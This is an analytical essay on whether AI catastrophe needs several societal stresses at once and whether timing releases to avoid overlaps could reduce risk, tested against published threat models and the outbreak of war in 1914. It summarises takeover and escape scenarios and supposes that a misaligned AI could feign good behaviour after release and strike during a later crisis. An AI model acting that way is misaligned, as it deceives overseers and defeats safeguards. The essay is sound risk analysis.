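# Keeping Separate Stresses from Coinciding as a Strategy Against AI Catastrophe

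## What the strategy claims and what it would have to show

Keeping stresses apart is a proposed way to lower the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). It assumes that a society can often cope with one serious stress at a time but may fail when several coincide. If so, people could lower the risk by changing when stresses occur, even if they prevented none of them.

Suppose a country goes through three troubles in ten years. In the second year it has a recession. In the fifth, the losing side in a presidential election refuses to accept the result, and the courts take four months to settle it. In the ninth, a company releases an AI model that finds software flaws much faster than anyone can repair them, and hospitals, banks and utilities spend a year catching up. Each time, the country has a working legislature, some money to spend and officials free to respond. Now suppose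 the same three troubles happen within six months. The legislature that should pass a relief budget is arguing over who is president. The agency that should coordinate the software repairs has an acting head and a hiring freeze. When the government warns of attacks on banks, half the country considers the government illegitimate, and the recession has already made depositors nervous.

### Load and capacity

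A *stress* is a condition with a start and an end that uses up a society's ability to respond, such as the recession or the election dispute. *Coping capacity* is the total load of stresses a society can handle at once without lasting breakdown. A *coincidence* is any overlap of two or more stresses, whatever the cause. A *capability jump* is a rise in what AI systems can do that outpaces safeguards. It lasts as a stress until the safeguards catch up, so defenders can shorten it by working faster.

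According to *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026), firms and states can experience such jumps as external shocks that abruptly overwhelm their rules and regulators, although the technology itself comes out of human choices and existing economic structures. That origin matters for timing because somebody decides when to release a model, whereas nobody picks the date of an earthquake.

The simplest model gives each stress a load L, a starting date and a duration. At any moment, add up the loads of the stresses then under way. Breakdown occurs when

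L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ > C,

where C is coping capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 10, the recession weighs 5, the election dispute 3 and the capability jump 4. The heaviest pair comes to 9, which the country survives, and all three come to 12, which it does not. If C were only 8, the recession and the jump would be enough by themselves. If C were 4, the recession alone would break the country and rearranging the dates would be pointless. So the strategy has something to offer only within a band, where capacity is at least as large as the heaviest single stress but smaller than some combination that could really occur.

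Stresses also leave damage behind. *Recovery time* is the time coping capacity needs to return to its earlier level after a stress ends. Suppose the recession leaves capacity at 6, and it climbs evenly back to 10 over two years. If the election dispute and the capability jump arrive together three months after the recession ends, their combined load of 7 exceeds the capacity of 6.5, and the country breaks down even though the recession is over. If they arrive after six months, capacity has reached 7 and the country just holds. The gap a planner needs depends on the size of the next stress as well as the speed of recovery, and it may be much shorter than the full recovery time.

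Shocks can do damage together without overlapping, as two hurricanes did in Puerto Rico in 2017. *Understanding Polycrisis* (Mark, Holder and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Hurricane Irma weakened the island's power grid, but emergency supplies went to other islands that had fared worse. Hurricane Maria made landfall two weeks later and overwhelmed the response. The paper also distinguishes systems whose capacity returns to its old level after a shock from systems that continuing stresses prevent from ever fully recovering. No gap between shocks is long enough for the second kind to recover, and Mark, Holder and colleagues think the present world is in that position because of damage to the climate and to ecosystems. This may well be true of farming in a hotter climate but not of the engineers and regulators whom a capability jump would keep busy.

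### Synchronous failure

The idea that simultaneous troubles could overwhelm a society comes from outside AI. In *Synchronous Failure*, a December 2002 speech in Washington, the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon listed five "tectonic stresses": population growth, environmental damage, energy supply, disease and the gap between rich and poor. He added two multipliers, the growing connectedness of societies and the growing destructive power of small groups. Then he asked what would happen if a climate shift ruined harvests across Asia, a financial crisis went around the world and terrorists struck several Western capitals, together or in quick succession. Institutions might be unable to keep up, and several stresses might also reach their crisis point at once and set off failures elsewhere. He guessed that the chance of such a convergence in the coming decades might be no more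 than 5, 10 or 15 percent.

The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* shows that by 2006, when he presented his book *The Upside of Down*, he had dropped disease from the list and given climate change its own entry. He kept the claim about convergence, which suggests that it never depended much on which stresses were on the list.

*Synchronous failure*, by Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), gives a fuller theory. Stresses build up slowly inside a system such as finance or energy until they exceed its capacity to cope, a condition the paper calls overload, and the system then shifts abruptly. Synchronous failure occurs when several systems do this at nearly the same time and their crises combine and spread. The paper's main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Oil rose from $90 to nearly $150 a barrel between January and June, and American petrol passed $4 a gallon in early June. Households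 in distant suburbs, with thin finances and commutes that often took two hours or more, began to default on their mortgages in larger numbers. Securities built on those mortgages lost their value, and in September the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The paper acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on the trigger, so the link through petrol prices is a proposal. If it is correct, the oil shock and the housing defaults did not coincide just by chance, because the first helped to cause the second. That is a difficulty for a strategy that depends on moving stresses apart.

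The overload ratio is the load model in another form, and it has the same weakness. Homer-Dixon and his co-authors assume valid and independent measures of both stress and capacity, but neither has an agreed unit. Without independent measures the model becomes circular, because one infers that a society's load was too great from the fact that it broke down.

A plain sum also leaves out interaction between stresses. Homer-Dixon and colleagues distinguish stresses that add, where any one could cause overload if it were strong enough, from stresses that multiply, where each is necessary, as an insect-borne disease needs both the pathogen and the insect. Stresses can also combine in mixed forms, such as "(X or Y) and Z". In the invented example, suppose the recession weighs 5, the capability jump weighs 4, and their interaction adds a tenth of their product, which is 2. The total is then 11,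 which exceeds the capacity of 10, although the plain sum of 9 would not. Stresses interacted in this way in East Africa in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted pesticide supplies while locusts were spreading. The stronger the interaction, the more a society gains by keeping the two stresses apart.

Planners could not reschedule most of the stresses Homer-Dixon describes, even in principle. Population growth and climate change have no end date to plan around. The timing strategy applies his idea of overload to shorter episodes, and the slow pressures enter the model mainly by gradually reducing C.

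Homer-Dixon and his co-authors also address the optimistic objection that multiple stresses have often spurred innovation and left societies better off. They reply that societies often waste these opportunities, and that tight global connections leave fewer unaffected countries to send help. History supports both sides. In a 2006 talk, Homer-Dixon pointed to San Francisco, which was rebuilt stronger after the 1906 earthquake, and to the Great Depression, which gave Roosevelt the chance to reform American capitalism but also gave Hitler his opportunity. The simple model ignores the possibility that capacity may settle above or below its starting level after a stress.

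### The dispute over "polycrisis"

The better-known word for converging troubles is *polycrisis*, which means that crises in several systems interact and do more harm together than they would separately. Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined it in the 1990s, Jean-Claude Juncker used it to describe the European Union's troubles as president of the European Commission, and the historian Adam Tooze popularised it in 2022. It was widely used at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023, and widely criticised. The historian Niall Ferguson called it an illusion. The columnist Gideon Rachman asked whether it meant anything more than "there's lots of bad stuff happening simultaneously and one thing can affect another."

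Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood, in *Earth's Polycrisis Is No Mere Illusion*, answered both men in a newspaper article, mostly by arguing that today's crises are more numerous, more diverse and more closely linked than those of the past. That is a reply to Ferguson. Rachman's complaint was about meaning, and a better answer to it came from Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*. They grant that the critics are right if the word covers any coincidence of crises, and they restrict it to crises with causal links between them. They then specify six forms that a link can take:

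- Two systems suffer from a common stress, as an ageing population strains both health care and the economy.
- One trigger sets off several crises, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did in energy and food.
- Stresses in different systems feed each other, as hunger and poverty do.
- A stress in one system produces a trigger in another. Climate heating disrupts habitats, for example, and so raises the chance that an animal virus reaches people and starts a pandemic.
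- A crisis in one system worsens the stresses in another or triggers a crisis there, as government spending during the Covid-19 pandemic triggered inflation.
- Two crises already under way worsen each other, as when a security crisis diverts money and attention from the climate.

Of these cases, separation can help most when crises already under way worsen each other, because the overlap itself causes the harm. It can help much less when one crisis brings on the next, since delaying the first only delays both. A single trigger is a *common cause*, an event or process that starts several stresses, so they are not independent. It will tend to bring them back together whatever the planner does. *Global Polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the article, illustrates this tendency with metronomes on a sliding platform. They start out of step, and the platform's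 movement soon brings them into the same rhythm.

So the objection that the word is empty fails, but listing possible links does not show that they are strong. Lawrence and colleagues themselves note that the World Economic Forum's maps of global risks record correlations, taken from surveys of leaders and experts in business, rather than causes. Other critics, whose case Mark and colleagues report, suspect that people see connections between weakly related events, and they argue that the response to one crisis often eases another. Lawrence and colleagues allow that one crisis can dampen another. For example, a stock market crash might knock out communications, which would slow the panic selling. The interaction term for such a pair is negative, so separating the two crises would do harm.

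### Four responses, only one of which concerns timing

A government that expected the recession, the disputed election and the capability jump could respond in four ways. It could prevent a stress, for instance by forbidding the company to build the model. It could reduce a stress, as unemployment insurance does for a recession and releasing a model only to vetted users does for a capability jump. It could raise capacity by training more engineers to repair software or by building up budget reserves. Or it could change only when a stress occurs, for instance by having the company wait until a president is securely in office. This fourth response is a *timing rule*, which delays one stress or brings it forward so that it does not overlap with another.

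In 2002, Homer-Dixon proposed a separate policy for each stress, to prevent or shrink it. He also proposed larger inventories, which raise capacity. In 2006 he gave the example of Canadian firms that had to close for a time after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because the border was shut and they held no stocks. His third proposal was to loosen the connections between systems, so that a failure in one is less likely to start a failure in the next. This reduces coincidences by preventing the later stress. None of these remedies changes when a stress occurs. Lawrence and colleagues likewise recommend buffers, firebreaks and less connectivity at vulnerable points. The diagnosis comes from this literature, but the remedy of changing the timing of stresses is an inference that others have drawn from it.

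Storage increases the capacity available when a stress arrives, though it is easy to mistake for a rule about timing. The Ming and Qing dynasties kept public granaries against famine, which carried grain from good years into bad ones. The granaries made more food available during droughts but did not affect when the droughts came.

A pause in AI development is harder to classify, because people may want it for any of the four reasons. One test is whether the delay would still be worth having if nobody did anything useful with the extra months. If the pause is valuable because engineers would build safeguards in the meantime, it shrinks the capability jump or raises capacity, and the state of the economy or the electoral calendar hardly matters. The pause is a timing rule if it would be worth having only because the election dispute will be over by then. Many real proposals would do some of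 both, and an advocate should not credit timing with what the safeguards would achieve.

### What an advocate has to show

Anyone who proposes a timing rule has to answer four questions. They come in this order because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. **Is the risk conjunctive?** A *conjunctive risk* needs several conditions to hold together, so that removing any one prevents the outcome. Some threat models do build an AI catastrophe out of interacting harms. But if a single AI system could bring the catastrophe about in a calm and prosperous year, moving its release would change only the year.

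2. **Are the stresses independent?** If they are, their frequency and length determine how often they overlap by chance, and one can calculate what a timing rule would save. If a common cause starts them, or if one starts another, they will coincide more often than that calculation implies, and moving one may simply drag the others along.

3. **Can any of them be moved?** Constitutions usually fix the date of an election, and nobody has reliable control over the date of a recession. A company can postpone a release, though perhaps not for long if a competitor is about to release something similar.

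4. **Does moving one cost less than the alternatives?** A delay of six months deprives people of six months of whatever good the model would have done. The same money and political effort might have gone into shrinking the stress or raising capacity, which would also help against troubles that nobody saw coming and so could not have scheduled around.

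## Deciding whether an AI catastrophe needs several stresses at once

Many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe describe several stresses, but one of them alone may be enough to cause it. This section first sets out the possible causal structures, then turns to the accounts.

### Three structures

Take two stresses, a capability jump and a constitutional crisis. The jump alone might be enough to cause a catastrophe, either stress might be enough, or it might take both at once. In the last case, the risk is conjunctive. The table shows when a catastrophe follows in each case.

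| Stresses under way | If the jump is enough | If either is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No |
| Capability jump only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constitutional crisis only | No | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A timing rule replaces a period from the last row with two periods, one with only the jump and one with only the crisis. If catastrophe requires both stresses, neither period ends in catastrophe and the rule has worked completely. If the jump is enough on its own, the catastrophe still happens, but on a different date. If either stress is enough on its own, the country goes through two dangerous periods instead of one and is no safer.

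Real cases will seldom be this clean, so it is useful to have a version with probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that the jump causes a catastrophe when it comes alone, p₂ the same chance for the crisis, and p₁₂ the chance when they coincide. Separating them lowers the risk by

p₁₂ − [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)],

where the bracket is the chance that at least one of the two separate periods ends badly. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are both 10 percent. The bracket is then 19 percent. If the stresses do not affect each other, p₁₂ is also 19 percent and separation gains nothing. If coinciding raises the chance to 40 percent, separation saves 21 points.

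A risk can also be partly conjunctive and partly disjunctive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a disaster that happens if C1 and C2 are both true, or if C3 is true. Keeping C1 and C2 from coinciding would prevent the first route to disaster, but C3 could still cause it.

The same entry cites Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI as a conjunctive model, which could mislead someone looking for support for a timing rule. Such a rule is useful only when the conditions that must coincide are stresses. Carlsmith's conditions include that people will be able to build highly capable planning systems and will have strong incentives to do so. His catastrophe requires all the conditions to hold, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. But they are lasting facts about technology and economics,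 so nobody could arrange for one to end before the next begins.

### Gradual damage has no date to move

An *accumulative risk* builds through gradual damage until a modest disturbance causes collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this with what she calls the decisive view, in which one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking control, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. She thinks researchers have focused on the decisive view and neglected accumulative risk.

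Her example is a 2040 scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Personalised propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals get into homes through networked appliances. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. The richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, years of disinformation lead to riots and hinder the repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

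Kasirzadeh explains a "perfect storm" as a confluence of factors that people could have managed one at a time. In her scenario, four or five problems grow side by side for more than a decade, all fed by the spread of AI, and the story gives none of them an end date. Only the cyberattack has a date, and the attacker chooses it. The phrase "perfect storm" could easily lead a reader to take the scenario as an argument for keeping stresses apart, but the catastrophe doesn't come from separate stresses happening to coincide.

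In the load model, this kind of damage lowers coping capacity year after year. Suppose capacity starts at 10 and falls by half a point a year, and the attack imposes a load of 4. The society survives an attack in any of the first twelve years and in none after that, so postponing the attack from year 11 to year 13 would make it fatal. Preventing this particular attack would not help much either, because once capacity is low enough, another modest disturbance would have the same effect. Kasirzadeh does allow for partial recoveries along the way, so a shock during one of them might do less harm than a shock a few months earlier, but timing would not change the overall decline.

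She proposes monitoring accumulative risks through many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they track risk across the banking system. For decisive risks, she recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. She responds to the objection that nobody could track so many small interacting disruptions by arguing that the complexity is realistic and shows what to monitor. This is a better answer to the charge that the model is too complicated than to the charge that it is impractical, because she also says that researchers have not yet established the thresholds at which accumulated damage becomes dangerous.

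The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in a commentary on AI survival stories, explains why the warning may come late. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks ran down their cash reserves for decades, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Because the system withstood shocks until it reached a tipping point, regulators had no reason to tighten the rules before then. A planner who spaced out the stresses on such a system would see it survive each one and might conclude that the spacing had worked. Vredenburgh recommends stress tests, in which central banks calculate how a bank would fare under a sudden shock, and wants researchers to develop similar tests for AI. She adds that each decision to deploy another AI system adds very little risk. Postponing any single release may therefore not matter.

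### Bales's polycrisis model

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, comes closer to describing stresses that overload a society together. The threat model in Bales (2025), *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, consists of three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause several distinct harms.
- INTERACTION: the harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do in isolation.
- CATASTROPHE: the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

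He aims to show that the claims are plausible enough to deserve study, and does not argue that such a catastrophe is likely. The harms he considers include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. To show the scale, he cites the WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. When he finished the paper in February 2025, he described the cyber abilities of language models as rudimentary. They no longer are, so this part of HARMS is now stronger.

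Bales argues for INTERACTION by proposing a general mechanism rather than going through the harms in pairs. He suggests that some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to all the others. Unemployment and inequality can break the social contract, as more people compete for places in the elite, those who fail try to overthrow it, and the conflict weakens the state. Responding to harms also uses up money, staff and attention, as in Britain, where hospitals had little spare capacity at the peaks of Covid-19. Repeated disasters can wear people out. A rich elite with private hospitals and gated communities may be insulated from the damage and so see less reason to act. Disinformation can leave people unable to agree on what the problem is.

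Of the four mechanisms in Bales's case, only the exhaustion of resources behaves like a temporary load. An overstretched hospital system gets its beds back when the wave of patients ends, so a second emergency does less damage if it comes later. Damage to the social contract, to the interests of the elite and to public knowledge would take years to develop and perhaps longer to repair, and it lowers capacity in the way Kasirzadeh describes. A timing rule could therefore draw support from only the first mechanism, and Bales's paper does not indicate how much of the harm would come through it.

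Bales also assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions, and that change is slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions. Any timing rule needs this last assumption about pace, which Bales contrasts with radical change over weeks, days or hours. If change came that fast, a government could still set a release date beforehand, but it would have no time to react to a crisis by postponing the next stress.

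The model also describes something weaker than a strictly conjunctive risk, since the catastrophe could occur without the interactions. In a footnote, Bales says CATASTROPHE could be strengthened to rule this out, but he requires only that the interactions make the catastrophe much worse or more likely. Of his three routes to catastrophe, one is a takeover by AI systems and the other two are slow shifts. In the first shift, power concentrates until a few states or companies hold nearly all of it. In the second, groups that delegate decisions to AI outcompete groups that refuse, until AI systems make most of the choices that shape society. Bales notes that this second shift could happen without a polycrisis.

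His tentative remedies fit the model. He suggests focusing on the concentration of power, which plays a part in every route, and protecting society's capacity to engage with problems reflectively and cooperatively. Neither remedy changes the timing of events. He also accepts that one harm can reduce another, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation. If so, a rule that kept accidents well away from a capability jump might remove the warning that would have prepared people for the jump.

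### Hobbhahn's powder keg

*Catastrophe through Chaos* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a scenario in which several stresses coincide. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety lab Apollo Research, thinks things may well go right, but he expects this to be the typical way they go wrong if they do. He supposes that developers learn to align AI systems well enough to make them enormously useful, but have no reliable way to align a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people). In his scenario, getting from those useful systems to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. At least three companies are within six months of each other, none will pause voluntarily, and neither the companies nor the government has a plan for what comes next.

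During that period, five dangers become serious at about the same time. A war might break out over who leads in AI. Some state or group might use AI to create a pandemic. A company might grow too powerful for any government to control, a country might grow too powerful for the others, or a misaligned AI might take over. Everyone acts reasonably given their incentives and time pressure, and eventually "at least one part of this powder keg explodes".

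The words "at least one" make this a case of alternative causes, even though the dangers coincide. If diplomats prevented the war, the other four dangers would remain. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, and it stays at 41 percent if the dangers arrive in different decades. Overlap matters only if it makes each danger harder to handle. Hobbhahn gives reasons to expect that it would, since people decide under time pressure and institutions fail to coordinate. If overlap raised each chance to 15 percent, the total would be 56 percent, and keeping the dangers apart would lower it by about 15 percentage points.

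No one could separate the five dangers, because AI progress drives them all and they intensify together. Delaying the whole transition would delay all five. Stretching it out would help more, by giving each institution longer to deal with each problem, but this would reduce the load at any one time rather than separate the dangers. Hobbhahn finds the scenario unsatisfying because it gives him no single problem to concentrate on. He recommends a triage mentality in which people favour work that could reduce risk within a year.

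Alternative dangers also make delay harder to judge. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that measures against one bad outcome may worsen another. Restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted parties makes misuse harder, but it also gives more power to those who have access. Similarly, if a company holds back a release until a political crisis is over, the public is safer from misuse in the meantime, but only the company has the model.

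### The case for a single sufficient cause

The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause a catastrophe without the help of a recession or a constitutional crisis. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives the reasoning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do science and engineering at a human level. It argues that without a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, such systems will not value human survival, will have reasons to get rid of people who could interfere with them, and will soon be able to do so because developers will keep improving them.

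The last step matters most for timing. Engineers can deliberately optimise an AI for mathematics or engineering, which evolution never did for the human brain, and software improves with more computing power. Developers also use far more computing power to train a system than to run it, which suggests they could run a great many copies once it is trained. MIRI holds that any one of several such advantages would be enough for AI to outperform people quickly. If that is right, the AI does not need lucky circumstances. However, this argument is about outperforming people in science, and getting from there to defeating a society that is on its guard takes further steps.

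A second argument in the opposing case is that there are many ways to fail. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90 percent, not counting misuse. He objected to the common picture of ruin as a narrow target that humanity would hit only through bad luck. He argued that ruin would follow if people lacked any one of three things: a strategy for deploying AGI that keeps others from destroying the world, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and an organisation whose internal workings let it use both safely.

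The chance of success depends heavily on how the three requirements are related. If they are independent, a 10 percent chance of overall success implies about a 46 percent chance of meeting each one, which is a moderate estimate. But an organisation competent enough to solve alignment might also be more likely to manage itself well. If the requirements always succeed or fail together, the overall chance rises to 46 percent. Soares may still be right that all three are necessary, even if his figure is too high. His requirements do not include economic or political stresses, which matters for timing. A calm year might make coordination easier, but it would not provide a method of alignment.

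Kaj Sotala also lists routes to disaster in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019). In his 2018 summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, he complained that most discussion followed one story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. In the chapter, he varies each part of that story. An AI might become dangerous through faster hardware or by improving itself, it might gain autonomy in different ways, and there might be one AI or many. Sotala adds that dangerous abilities could appear well before superintelligence.

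He also distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which would let an AI dominate the world completely, from a major one, which is only enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. This lower threshold adds routes to disaster, which weakens the case for timing. But how much ability an AI needs for a major advantage must depend on how strong society's defences are, so the condition of society still matters.

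Bales replies to sceptics who doubt that AI will be capable enough to seize power or ambitious enough to try. He thinks these doubts carry less weight in a society already in a polycrisis, for two reasons. First, if power is concentrated, the AI systems that serve the powerful start with a great deal of it and can gain more in a single strike. He cites the theory that the Spanish conquered much of South America more easily than North America because power was more centralised in South America. A takeover would therefore need less ability, and because the attempt would be less risky, it would also need less ambition. Second, a weakened society is less likely to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. He offers these points as an addition to the existing arguments for takeover, not as an independent argument.

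The condition of society changes the odds of catastrophe by an amount that depends on the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a formula that can show this. Each factor contributes to a total, each pair of factors contributes a further term, and the logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. The formula is uncalibrated and the paper does not treat the score as a probability, but reading it as one, with invented numbers, illustrates the effect. Suppose the total is −4 in a quiet year, a weakened society adds 1, a capability jump adds 3, and their combination adds another 2. The chance of catastrophe is then 5 percent in a year with only the weakness, 27 percent in a year with only the jump, and 88 percent in a year with both. If the weakness and the jump fall in different years, the chance of catastrophe over those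 two years is about 30 percent.

If the jump adds 7 instead of 3 and everything else stays the same, the jump alone has a 95 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and separation lowers the risk by only about four percentage points. So both sides can be right about different systems. A timing rule may help a good deal against an AI that could defeat only a distracted society, but hardly at all against one that could also defeat an attentive society.

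A misaligned system might also be able to wait. If it gains from a weakened society and understands this, it has a reason to behave well after a carefully timed release and then act during the next crisis. The danger from the capability jump would then last much longer than the planner supposed, because the safeguards would not have caught up with a threat they failed to detect. Separating stresses works better against human criminals who misuse a model through flaws that engineers can find and repair.

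Sienicki and Sienicki describe disturbances that are manageable separately but more damaging together as one possible pathway to catastrophe. They do not claim that this pathway is likelier than others, and they add that a single action could have very large effects. Their caution seems a fair reading of the arguments on both sides, none of which establishes how capable a misaligned system would have to be to cause a catastrophe.

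### A Stanford model of disasters to 2075

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024), from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, presents a numerical model that follows 19 indicators from 2025 to 2075, including economic growth, trade as a share of output, the number of networked devices and the cost of sequencing a genome. The researchers wrote five scenarios: a boom followed by a collapse, a climate disaster, runaway AI, an escape of engineered organisms, and a world war. They projected the indicators for each one, then combined scenarios to see what would happen if disasters came close together.

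They report that the world recovers within 25 years from even a deeply catastrophic single event. When several catastrophes occur close together around the middle of the period, a long depression follows, with no visible recovery within 25 years. This is the pattern an advocate of separation would hope to see.

However, this pattern comes from the model's assumptions. In the single-disaster scenarios, a shock usually slows growth, and the researchers modeled the recovery on the Great Depression, with effects that last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years. For the combined scenarios, they made growth negative across the indices and allowed only a minimal rebound before 2075. For the "monster" scenario, in which all the disasters happen, they multiplied the downward impact by a further 1.1 to 1.3. The model therefore cannot show that disasters interact, because the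 researchers assumed that they do and calculated what would follow.

These choices can greatly change the model's result. Suppose an index stands at 100 and normally grows by 3 percent a year. A "high" shock in the model halves the growth rate, so the index reaches 145 after 25 years. If two shocks together turn the growth into a decline of 3 percent a year, the index falls to 47. Applying the multiplier of 1.3 to that decline brings it to 37. Most of the difference between 145 and 37 comes from changing the sign of the growth rate, and the multiplier accounts for only 10 points.

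The number of disasters required also varies within *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*. The abstract gives three to five with a modest interaction, the discussion gives five to seven if each disaster merely adds its damage to the rest, and the conclusion gives two or more. Some of the variation reflects different assumptions about interaction, which again shows that these assumptions drive the result. The single scenarios contain oddities too. In the world war scenario, a nuclear winter in 2070 cuts output to a fifth of its 2025 level, and by 2075 output has barely returned to the 2025 level, which would take growth of about 38 percent a year.

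A more basic problem for AI is that the model measures catastrophe by economic growth. In the runaway AI scenario, output rises steeply because AI brings enormous growth to the elites allied with it. A takeover that leaves the economy booming would not count as a catastrophe under this measure, so the model can't be used to work out whether such a takeover would need help from other disasters. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that they modelled only the effects on growth and that they have no explicit evidence against worrying about single risks. Their work is useful for showing what strong interaction would imply, but historical evidence and measurement are still needed to establish how strong the interaction is.

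### The removal test

Without a reliable model, analysts can still examine scenarios one at a time. They can replace one stress in a scenario with ordinary conditions, ask whether the catastrophe still follows, then restore that stress and repeat the test with the next. If only removing the AI system prevents the catastrophe, the AI is the single sufficient cause. If the catastrophe still follows whichever stress is removed, because another would cause it, the causes are alternatives. If removing any one stress prevents it, the catastrophe requires all of them, and a timing rule is worth considering.

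| Scenario | Stress removed | Does the catastrophe still follow? | What timing could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh's perfect storm | The cyberattack on power grids | Probably, after some other disturbance | Little, since the damage is gradual |
| Bales: loss of control to AI | A wave of cyberattacks | Quite possibly | Little |
| Bales: takeover of a weakened society | The political crisis | Depends on how capable the AI is | Something, if the AI needs the weakness |
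| Hobbhahn's powder keg | The international conflict | Yes, through one of the other four dangers | Little, since all five share a cause |
| Soares's ruin | A recession | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Recession, disputed election and capability jump within six months | Any one of the three | No, if the load then stays within capacity | A great deal |

Only the last row is conjunctive throughout, and that row is the invented example, whose loads were chosen to make it so. Among the published accounts, the best candidate is the use of a dangerous but not overwhelming AI to take over a weakened society, or a comparable case of misuse. Advocates of a timing rule would do well to base their argument on this narrower set of cases.

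The test is easy to misapply because a detailed story makes every detail look necessary, so someone besides the scenario's author should also judge it. Formulas can mislead in the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that multiplying all the risk factors together assumes each is indispensable, because a zero for any factor makes the product zero. That assumption needs its own justification for each pathway. Where the answer is "less likely" rather than "no", the tester should estimate the chances with and without the overlap and compare them using the formula for p₁₂.

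The test deletes a stress from the scenario, but a timing rule only postpones it. The tester should therefore also put the stress back a year later and work out what happens. For example, if a company holds back a model until the courts have settled an election, the tester should consider the model's release with the new president in office and the same flaws still in the banks' software. If the catastrophe still happens a year late, timing could not have prevented it, even though the test found that removing the political crisis would.

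## Testing the idea against the outbreak of war in 1914

The removal test is easier to trust when the catastrophe actually happened. The First World War is a good case to test, because the powers that fought it had settled four serious crises in the previous nine years without fighting each other. If the difference in 1914 was that several troubles happened to arrive together, a delay of a year or two might have prevented the war.

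### The powers and their crises

By 1914 the great powers of Europe had formed two groups. Germany had a close alliance with Austria-Hungary, an empire of many nationalities under the elderly Franz Josef, and a less reliable one with Italy. France had an alliance with Russia, and Britain had drawn close to both. Serbia, a small kingdom on Austria-Hungary's southern border, looked to Russia for protection and hoped one day to acquire Bosnia. The four crises were these:

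- **1905:** Germany challenged France's growing control over Morocco.
- **1908–9:** Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina. Serbia and Russia protested, but they backed down when Germany supported Austria.
- **1911:** Germany and France quarrelled over Morocco again.
- **1912–13:** Serbia, Bulgaria and Greece drove the Ottoman Empire out of nearly all its European territory, and Austria-Hungary came close to attacking Serbia.

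On 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo, Bosnia. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary, which sent Serbia an ultimatum and then declared war. Russia mobilised, Germany declared war on Russia and France and invaded Belgium, and by 4 August Britain had entered the war. Historians call these weeks the July Crisis.

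The historian William Mulligan, in *First World War*, notes that the great powers had been at peace with one another for 44 years, and asks why a general war did not come much earlier if the system was so militarised. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, make this a test for any explanation. Hostile alliances, rivalries and aristocratic cultures had all been in place for years, so a theory that relies on them also has to explain why earlier crises passed without a general war. The claim that the war was "over-determined", meaning that several sets of causes were each enough to produce it, has the same problem, because one of them should then have produced it in 1909 or 1912.

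### Powder kegs and sparks

Long before Hobbhahn used the image for AI, historians described Europe in 1914 as a powder keg that needed only a spark. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, work out what the metaphor implies. The keg is a background condition that lasts for some time, and the spark is a brief event. An explosion requires both at the same moment, so the risk is conjunctive in the terms used here.

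Historians who accept this much can still disagree about which cause mattered more. Goertz and Levy suggest that people usually blame the rarer one. When a smoker's house explodes, they blame the gas leak, because he has lit thousands of matches without harm. On an oil rig, where gas is often present, they blame the worker who lit a cigarette. The rule also works for prevention, since rare events are easier to prevent than common ones.

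The value of a delay therefore depends on how long the keg stays explosive and how often a suitable spark comes along. If the yearly chance of a suitable spark is q and the keg stays explosive for n years, the chance of an explosion is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table uses invented values of q, but its periods reflect the views Goertz and Levy describe. Many analysts see danger from about 1912 to 1918, while others see only a couple of dangerous years.

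| Chance of a suitable spark each year | Explosive for two years | Explosive for six years |
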